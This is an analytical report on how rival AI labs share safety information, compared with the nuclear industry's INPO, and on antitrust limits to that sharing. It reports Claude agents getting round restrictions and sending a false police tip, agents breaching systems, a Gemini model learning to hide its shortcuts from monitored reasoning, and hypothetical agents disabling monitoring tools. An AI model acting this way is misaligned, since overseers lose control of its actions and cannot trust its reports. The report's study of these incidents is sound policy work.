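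Labs also pay jointly for tests that outsiders write. The Forum's four founding companies and several charitable donors set up a $12 million fund for safety research. One project it supported is a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Any lab's safety team can now use it to check whether a model could help someone do dangerous work. Few customers choose a model for its safety in virology, so labs lose little competitive advantage by sharing such a test.

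### Joint work against copying

Labs also have a common interest in stopping others from copying their models. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on many answers from a rival's model, against the rival's terms. Meserole told Congress that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic warned about the practice within two weeks of one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a paper on it dated the same day as Anthropic's warning.

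Pooling data would help the labs catch companies that copy their models. A company that sent 100,000 questions to one lab might attract attention, but if it split them among four labs and hundreds of accounts, each lab would see only a small part of the activity. The labs have not disclosed how much of this data they have pooled. Legal doubts may be limiting what they share, since Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may legally share and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

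Labs have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against copying, since a cheap copy of a model takes sales from its maker. That cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would tell one another about their own failures.

### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. Amazon develops its own models but has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but the Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon told the US Commerce Department instead of telling Anthropic directly.

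Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the flaw with White House officials and the treasury secretary on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. The next day the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and a related model without its approval. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both models offline. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

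Anthropic thought the flaw was minor because it mostly involved asking the model to read a program's code and fix its faults. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw Amazon's report, told Axios that people defending their own software would ask the same questions. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic was to blame for the shutdown because it had not taken the problem seriously.

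The shutdown probably hurt Amazon as an investor in Anthropic, so a wish to take Anthropic's customers does not convincingly explain what Amazon did. The Forum's agreement gives jailbreaks as its first example of a weakness, and reporting one reveals little about how a lab trains its models. But this report did Anthropic great harm because the government acted on it. Labs may now hesitate to show rivals a flaw that the rivals could take to officials. INPO guards its reports closely for the same reason.

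The dispute also led to more cooperation. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and the Frontier Model Forum later released its own version. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores, which measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If labs rate jailbreaks in the same way, a lab that receives many reports can deal with the worst first, much as INPO picks out the significant events.

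Anthropic opened a channel for anyone to report jailbreaks that could help an attacker use Fable 5 to hack computers. People who report a jailbreak are free to tell other labs whose models have the same flaw. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* welcomed this but noted that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

### The September 2026 talks

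On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had begun to discuss a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal.

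By late September the labs had a tentative name for their group, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch it without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order that would have provided it failed to win enough support in the administration. Stan also reports that the group would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The labs have not said how the group would enforce those standards.

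Such a body would do part of INPO's work if it received the incident reports, analysed them and sent the lessons to every lab. If it only decided what labs had to publish, rivals might learn little more than they do now. Certified auditors, like those of the Center for Offshore Safety, would not take lessons back to a competing company.

Labs outside the talks may not trust the new body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the large labs' cooperation "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The labs have not disclosed whether they exchanged any fault reports during those weeks, so the talks are evidence that they want common rules, but not that they have become more candid with one another.

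### What rivals can read in public

Labs can also learn about rivals' failures from what those rivals publish. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June, so a rival whose agents had the same weakness may have kept running them for months before it could read the warning.

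On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

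Part of such a delay comes from the lab not noticing the incident. A nuclear operator usually knows within minutes that a reactor has shut down, but a lab may run thousands of agents and discover only weeks later what one of them did. Other delays occur after the lab has discovered the incident. OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. By comparison, NASA's experts read each pilot's report within three days.

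Public reports sometimes explain what caused a problem as well as describing it. On 13 October Google described a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The company had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then mentioned shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the penalty had partly taught it to hide them. Another lab could use this account to check its own training for the same error.

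Researchers at rival labs also write papers together. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and two safety research groups. It offers a mathematical explanation of how habits spread through a model during reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good results. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours habits that help in many kinds of task, such as working out what will be rewarded.

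Labs choose which failures to publish and when. In November, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of compulsory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI rules, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### How this compares with INPO

| | What INPO's members do | What AI labs do |
|---|---|---|
| Performance data | Every plant sends the same measures regularly, including its monthly output | No known equivalent |
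| Faults and near misses | Plants log them and report them to INPO | Forum members share some weaknesses and threats, and labs publish selected incidents, often months later |
| Lessons | INPO looks for patterns, alerts every plant and checks how each responds | The Forum issues guidance and a rating scale, but nobody is known to check whether labs act on them |
| Inspection | Teams of about 20, mostly from other utilities, visit plants | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 |
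| Staff on loan | About 60 people work at INPO | No known equivalent |
| Ratings | Chief executives see how named plants rank | Outsiders such as the Future of Life Institute publish grades |
| Membership | Every US nuclear utility | Six companies |

The largest gap is in inspection. No lab is known to let a rival's staff regularly examine its training, internal monitoring or unreleased models. METR had much deeper access to Anthropic in 2026 than OpenAI's testers had in 2025, but METR doesn't build frontier models, so its staff had no competing product to improve with what they saw. They also could not take what they learned back to another lab and fix the same problem there. Reviewers on INPO's visits can do this at their own plants, which is one of the main benefits of the visits.

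Labs also have no routine for sharing near misses, and each decides case by case whether to share an agent's odd behaviour. If five labs each saw an agent switch off a monitoring tool once in a year, the pattern might go unnoticed, whereas INPO finds such patterns when several nuclear plants report the same pump failure.

The labs may share more than the public can see. INPO doesn't publish its members' reports either, and the Forum has good reasons to keep jailbreaks secret. But outsiders know that INPO has inspectors and compares data from every plant, and they don't know of anything similar at the Forum.

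### Does leakage explain what labs share?

The exchanges between labs mostly fit the idea that labs share more when competitors can learn little of commercial use from it. The Frontier Model Forum's members tell one another about jailbreaks and attackers, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that were already on sale. The labs don't routinely give one another data on the pace of their research, and Anthropic had METR's evidence about its pace redacted.

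However, reports about attackers are also less embarrassing than reports about a lab's own mistakes, such as an agent deceiving its staff. Warning others about a foreign hacking group makes a lab look vigilant. The labs could therefore be choosing what to share to protect their reputations, which would produce much the same pattern of sharing.

Labs' reports about their own agents help separate these explanations. A lab can describe what an agent did without revealing how it trained the agent, so little leaks to competitors, but the embarrassment and legal risk can be high. If leakage were the main obstacle, we would expect labs to share these reports quickly and routinely. Instead, they have published selected cases, often after months. This suggests that fear of blame is a separate obstacle, as are the difficulty of noticing what agents do and the lack of anyone whose job is to collect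 the reports.

Some of what labs publish fits neither explanation well. Google's account of its training mistake was embarrassing and revealed something about its methods. Van der Weij and colleagues published ideas that could help any lab train its models. Each disclosure may have done the publisher less harm than it appears to. Researchers had warned for more than a year that penalising a model's written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, so Google mainly confirmed a known danger. A general theory also reveals less than the details of a particular training run. But researchers may want other labs to avoid dangerous mistakes, or want credit for their discoveries, whether or not the company profits.

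The agreement's coverage of dangerous capabilities is harder to judge. A competitor would value knowing that a rival's unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, yet the six companies agreed that they could share such information. The Forum reports that they have shared information of every kind the agreement covers, but its specific examples are vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols. If the labs share findings about dangerous capabilities before a model's release, they are more open than the leakage argument predicts, but once the model is on sale, a rival could discover most of them by testing it.

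Competition gives labs a convincing reason to keep a rival's inspectors away from their training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold brief, prompt reports of what their AI agents did wrong. Before 1979, nuclear utilities did not reliably share similar warnings even though they had no competitors.

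## Does antitrust law stop AI labs from sharing safety information?

American antitrust law probably lets AI labs share most reports of faults and near misses, but it may forbid them from agreeing to delay a new model. People often call both "safety cooperation", which makes the legal risk of sharing information look larger than it is.

Antitrust law mattered less to the utilities that founded INPO. It protects customers from companies that agree not to compete, and utilities with separate territories had little competition to give up. They also couldn't use safety meetings to raise household electricity prices, because state commissions set those prices.

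Utilities weren't exempt from antitrust law, though. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail Power, a Midwestern utility that had refused to supply towns that wanted to run their own local grids. Federal law also required an antitrust review before most new commercial reactors could get a licence. But the case and the reviews were about who could buy and transmit electricity, not what utilities told one another about accidents.

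It is unclear whether INPO ever asked the government for antitrust clearance. In 2000, when electricity markets were opening to competition, the utilities' joint research body, EPRI, requested clearance for a plan to let energy companies warn one another about cyberattacks. The Justice Department replied that it did not intend to challenge the plan, which barred companies from discussing prices, purchasing or future products. AI labs could put similar limits on an exchange of incident reports.

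### What the law forbids competitors to do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts apply it in two main ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, so a court condemns them without asking whether the companies had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

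Safety doesn't easily fit into that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would get dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so companies could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that it was unsafe to compete.

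The decision applies only when an agreement restrains competition. If the engineers had just shared reports of collapsed bridges, they could still have competed on price, so they would have had no restraint to justify.

Section 1 also requires an agreement. A lab that publishes its own failures, or decides alone to delay a model, has made no agreement with anyone. Antitrust law therefore can't explain why OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, or why labs are often slow to publish what their agents did.

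### Exchanging incident reports

Suppose a lab tells five rivals that one of its agents switched off a monitoring tool, and explains how the agent did it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, because none of the labs has promised to charge more or sell less, and their customers may get safer products. Felstead thinks exchanges like this are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and most would probably survive a challenge.

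The antitrust risk comes from any commercial plans the report reveals. If the lab mentions that the agent runs on a model due for release in March at half the current price, a rival might delay its own price cut until then. Competition could weaken in this way even without a formal agreement.

The lab could explain how the agent had switched off the tool without giving the date, the price or its customers' names. It would want to keep most of those details from its rivals anyway, so antitrust law is little extra obstacle to a carefully written report.

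A warning about an unreleased model's dangerous abilities is harder to edit, because it reveals something about the coming product. The lab could reduce the risk by giving the warning to a neutral body, which could tell the other labs what to test for without saying which lab's model prompted the warning.

### Agreeing on common tests

Labs can usually write a safety test together without much legal risk, and they still compete if each decides for itself whether to release a model that fails. The risk grows if they also agree on what to do with the results. If they promise one another not to sell any model that fails, a court may see an agreement to restrict output.

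A common test can also keep a competitor out of the market. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with people who would vote against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper alternative. They won by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that one of them, Allied Tube, was not immune from antitrust liability, although companies are generally free to argue for the safety standards they prefer.

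An AI test could have the same effect. Google could easily afford a test that cost $20 million to run, but the cost might stop a start-up from releasing a model. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would carry less legal risk if smaller companies could help write its tests and afford to take them.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have feared attracting regulators' attention. Wanting to protect their unreleased products would explain the choice just as well.

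### Agreeing to delay a release

An agreement to delay models is much riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy. Felstead examines a scheme by two AI policy researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other labs stop work on similar models. They resume once they have studied the danger and put safeguards in place. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause:

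| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Contract between labs | Each lab promises the others that it will pause | High, because a court may treat the contract as illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells them when to pause | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product |
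| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, compliance checks and penalties for cheating. These features would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an agreement. Looser promises would carry less legal risk, but the labs would be less likely to keep them.

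The labs could ask a court to apply the rule of reason because a safety pause is new and unusual. Courts have sometimes made such exceptions. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the *per se* rule because teams can't play without agreeing on some rules. But AI labs can sell models without agreeing on anything. The Court also still ruled against the television restrictions.

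Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have to distinguish their case from *Professional Engineers*. Felstead thinks they could argue that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the labs. A judge might accept this, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

A safety promise can easily raise antitrust problems. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI, and to start helping that rival. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would probably need the rival's consent to help, and a court might treat the two promises together as an agreement to restrict output.

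### Existing forms of legal protection

Labs that want more certainty have several options, but each covers only part of what they might do.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research and testing, and lower damages if the companies notify the government | Doesn't cover agreements to restrict sales | In force since 1993, extending a 1984 law |
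| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | An antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | Doesn't cover other AI dangers | Expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only temporarily |
| Business review letter | A statement of whether the Justice Department intends to sue over a particular plan | Doesn't bind private plaintiffs | Available, but no AI labs had used it for safety work by November 2025, according to Felstead |
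| Guidelines on collaboration between competitors | An explanation of how the two federal antitrust agencies judge joint projects | Didn't bind the courts | Withdrawn in December 2024 |

The research law fits joint testing best. It covers experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. A company that loses an antitrust case normally pays three times the harm it caused. If labs had notified the government of their project and a court later found that it caused $100 million of harm, they would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. But Felstead notes that the law protects companies that are making or carrying out a contract, so an informal phone warning might not qualify.

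The cyber-threat law gives stronger protection because it exempts covered exchanges from antitrust law. A warning about a foreign group using an AI model to attack companies should qualify. A report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face might qualify too, since the agents attacked a computer system. A report of a jailbreak that extracts advice on growing a virus probably would not. The law also doesn't protect exchanges about prices or future competitive plans.

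Felstead still described the cyber exemption as in place in March 2026. But a law that can lapse during a budget dispute is a poor basis for a permanent exchange like INPO's.

A business review letter could cover a wider range of dangers, since labs can describe any plan. The Justice Department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that labs have held back because they fear the last answer, which would leave them no safer and might draw attention to their plan. A favourable letter states only what the department intends at the time.

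Under the withdrawn guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge projects between companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, or research projects that faced at least three independent competitors. Felstead doubts that either assurance would have helped the leading AI labs, but thinks that new guidelines could include one written for safety research.

By June 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, had opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI labs.

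### Does fear of antitrust law deter the labs?

In November 2025 Felstead argued that labs avoid working closely together because they fear antitrust action, even though most safety cooperation is probably legal. Federal agencies, state governments and private plaintiffs can all sue. A lab that expects to win might still decide that sharing information isn't worth the legal bills. In the inequality that compares the benefits and drawbacks of a warning, the risk of a lawsuit raises L, the term for leakage and legal exposure.

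Felstead proposes several ways to lower that cost:

- Congress could extend the research law to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided they are open, temporary and subject to review.
- It could create an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier AI, modelled on the cyber-threat law.
- The agencies could issue new guidelines that protect joint safety research.
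- The Justice Department could invite labs to apply for business review letters.

The second proposal would help an exchange like INPO's most, because it would cover a lab's own accidents as well as attacks by outsiders. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill of this kind. The bill would protect exchanges meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk", but would let the agencies ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition.

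There is little evidence that fear of antitrust law has stopped labs from sharing safety information. Felstead cites Anthropic's requests for clearer rules, but doesn't identify any exchange that a lab abandoned on legal advice, and a lab that wants looser rules has a reason to complain about the current ones. The Frontier Model Forum's six members have exchanged jailbreaks and other weaknesses without a special exemption, although its director has asked Congress for more clarity. Oil companies wanted similar assurances after the Deepwater Horizon spill, so the worry isn't unique to AI.

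Some antitrust lawyers think the labs already have considerable freedom to work together on safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the recent debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Fear of antitrust law is a more convincing reason to avoid discussing unreleased models than to keep quiet about an agent's past mistakes.

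### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for labs to improve their models more slowly. The plan's first step was for each lab to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. The second was for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

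Yildirim quotes the essay's request that the US government "mediate or at least enable" cooperation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

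The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected that same day. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. New rules could make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and an exemption could then let the established companies stop competing with one another.

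This objection applies more strongly to a joint slowdown than to an exchange of fault reports. A start-up would suffer if the largest labs agreed on how fast everyone could develop models. It would suffer much less if they warned one another about a faulty monitoring tool, unless they kept the warning from the start-up. An antitrust exemption could deal with that by protecting only exchanges that smaller labs can join.

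Ferguson isn't against all guidance. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Three days after Ferguson spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the potential harm to paying subscribers. The consumers want three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

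Such claims can be expensive. Suppose 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year in total, and a court decided that slower progress had made the service worth 5 percent less. Their loss would be $120 million a year, and the tripled damages would be $360 million. Any one of the companies could be liable for the full amount.

Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay is not the same as making a deal. In a 2007 case, the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show that they conspired.

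The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* it may not need to. It also cites Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accepted that reasoning, labs might become less willing to ask openly what the law allows.

Two senators had tried to change the law before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress usually passes this bill every year, so senators often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone.

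The labs' own request met more resistance. By October they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By this it meant that the labs wanted protection from competitors. Critics of monopoly were also hostile, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

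Congress had apparently not passed the defence bill by 17 November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged it to do so without provisions that might harm the AI chip industry. It is unclear whether the final version will include the exemption.

On the same day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts. The Chamber asked them whether AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, and one wanted the agencies to answer requests promptly.

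Their reasons varied. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition, and preferred guidance because the agencies could change it more easily than Congress could amend a law. A third wanted the government to regulate the labs directly, because the leading developers had shown that they would not put safety first on their own. At least one expert was open to an exemption.

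The Chamber didn't ask about the easier case of labs exchanging fault reports. The agencies could cover it in a few pages by listing what a report may describe and what it must leave out, such as prices, customers and release dates. EPRI's plan for sharing cyberattack warnings set similar limits in 2000.

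## Which arrangements lower the cost of sharing between rivals?

In the earlier example, a company lost $20 million by warning a rival about a fault and getting nothing back. Preventing the rival's accident was worth $30 million to it, but leakage and legal exposure (L) cost it $50 million. For such a warning to be profitable, an arrangement has to lower L, reduce the business that companies take from one another after an accident (B), raise the value of the lessons the company gets in return (R), or increase what a rival's accident costs everyone else (S).

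### A neutral body that removes names

A neutral body mainly lowers L. If it removed identifying details from labs' reports, as NASA does with pilots' reports, customers and lawyers would find it harder to use a report against the lab that wrote it. The body could also leave out training details that rivals would like to copy. If this cut L from $50 million to $15 million and the warning stayed just as useful, the company would gain $15 million by sending it.

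This protection would be weaker for AI labs because there are so few of them. The airlines' shared database had 44 members in 2013, so an airline reading a report would start with 43 possible authors. If each detail in the report fit a third of the companies in the industry, one detail would narrow the list to about 14, and a second to about 5. If only five labs took part, a lab would start with four possible authors, and one such detail would leave one or two.

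Sharing is also less risky when there are many reports. NASA has collected more than 2 million, so an airline would gain little by working out who wrote one of them. Labs might file only a few dozen serious reports a year, so a rival could study each one closely. Engineers who move between labs may also recognise a former employer's tools in a report.

The neutral body could protect the lab that reported a fault in two ways, though both would make the warning less useful. It could wait until a second lab had reported the same fault, which would delay the warning. It could also turn the report into a test for every lab to run on its own models, but a lab that failed the test would not learn what had caused the fault.

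Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that labs need an intermediary because sharing safety information directly risks breaking antitrust law. That seems too strong, since the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks. But Ball's proposal would also address another deterrent to sharing, the fear of lawsuits. Labs could choose to join a government-authorised private oversight body, and in return the law would protect them from claims over customers' misuse of their models.

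A lab could then report more safely how criminals had used its model. The protection wouldn't help a lab whose own agents had broken into a website during a test. Ball also wants several oversight bodies to compete, which could split the reports among them, and a body that saw reports from only two labs would find few patterns.

Amodei opposes this kind of bargain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from liability. A narrower rule could leave labs liable for the harm they cause but stop plaintiffs from using the labs' safety reports as evidence. It would resemble the rule that stops the FAA from using most reports submitted to NASA to punish pilots.

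### Reviewers who see secrets but can't pass them on

In February and March 2026, METR reviewed four competitors at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. Each company received a private report and could approve the use of its non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

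METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That review covered the risk that AI agents inside a lab might start operating without anyone's knowledge. In the November review, which was about progress, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of the company's research. This difference fits the idea that labs guard information about progress more closely than information about hazards, though two reviews can't settle the matter.

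In September, Amodei proposed placing evaluators permanently inside each lab, with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law. If every lab had to admit these evaluators, no lab would face a risk of leaks that its competitors avoided.

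Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can still make METR redact certain sensitive findings.

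Outside reviewers lower L because they don't sell a competing model. But they can reduce rivals' risk of an accident only as far as their contracts let them pass on what they find. In the example, suppose a reviewer could pass on enough to cut the rival's risk by half a percentage point instead of a full one, while revealing only a tenth of the secrets. The warning would be worth $15 million and cost $5 million, so sharing would pay.

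When outside evaluators inspect labs, the labs also lose the chance for their own engineers to bring back lessons from rivals, as INPO's visitors do for their plants. Suppose a Google engineer inspects Anthropic's monitoring and finds an alarm that an AI agent could switch off. The engineer could then check Google's own alarm for the same flaw. If a METR evaluator found the flaw and then asked Google about its alarm, the question might reveal that another lab had a problem.

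Engineers who run AI systems every day may notice things that a full-time evaluator would miss, such as the shortcuts staff take before a release. Utilities that lend engineers to INPO's review teams also learn from seeing how other utilities work. A lab that admits an outside evaluator such as METR gets advice about its own systems but doesn't see how its rivals do things, so it learns less than it would by exchanging engineers with them.

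A Google engineer reviewing safety at Anthropic would also see how Anthropic trains its models. Labs could lend engineers to a neutral reviewer for a year and keep them away from similar work for a few months after they returned. AI methods change so quickly that many of the secrets would be out of date by then. But each lab would be without a skilled engineer on that work for more than a year, which is a serious disadvantage in a race.

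Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges worries that these ties make METR too lenient. A lab that wants to keep its secrets from other labs could also worry about them.

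A lab that picks its own reviewer may choose a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law require frontier developers to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. To stop labs from looking for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests a system for rating and assigning them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the system assigned one evaluator to several labs, that evaluator could spot faults the labs had in common, as INPO does for nuclear plants.

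Outside review may also reach labs that don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists xAI among the companies that in September accepted a voluntary White House accord that includes independent audits.

### Making every lab report

A lab that reports its failures alone can look worse than a rival that keeps quiet. Suppose two labs each have five serious incidents a year. If only one reports them, some of its customers switch to the other, which appears to have had none. If the law makes both labs report, customers see five at each. Compulsory reporting therefore prevents this form of business stealing. It could also raise R, but only if someone passes the reports on, because no lab could then take lessons from the others without contributing its own.

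California and the European Union already have reporting rules. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires every developer of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and one way to comply is to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What labs must report | Death or injury caused by stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
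| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Whether rivals see it | No, but the state must publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Not routinely, and officials must protect trade secrets |

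California's rules would miss many of the incidents that other labs could learn from. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal and the Claude model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police apparently injured nobody, so similar incidents in California would probably not count. The clause on deception comes closest to covering near misses, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

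The European code covers more. If the Medicare breach had hit a European government's system, OpenAI would probably have had five days to report it after learning that its agent was involved. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia. The code also calls for the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. The lab must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

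A rival could learn a great deal from a lab's safety report, including how the lab trains its models. The AI Office doesn't routinely show these reports to competitors, so labs can submit them with less fear of leakage, but competitors also miss any warnings the reports contain.

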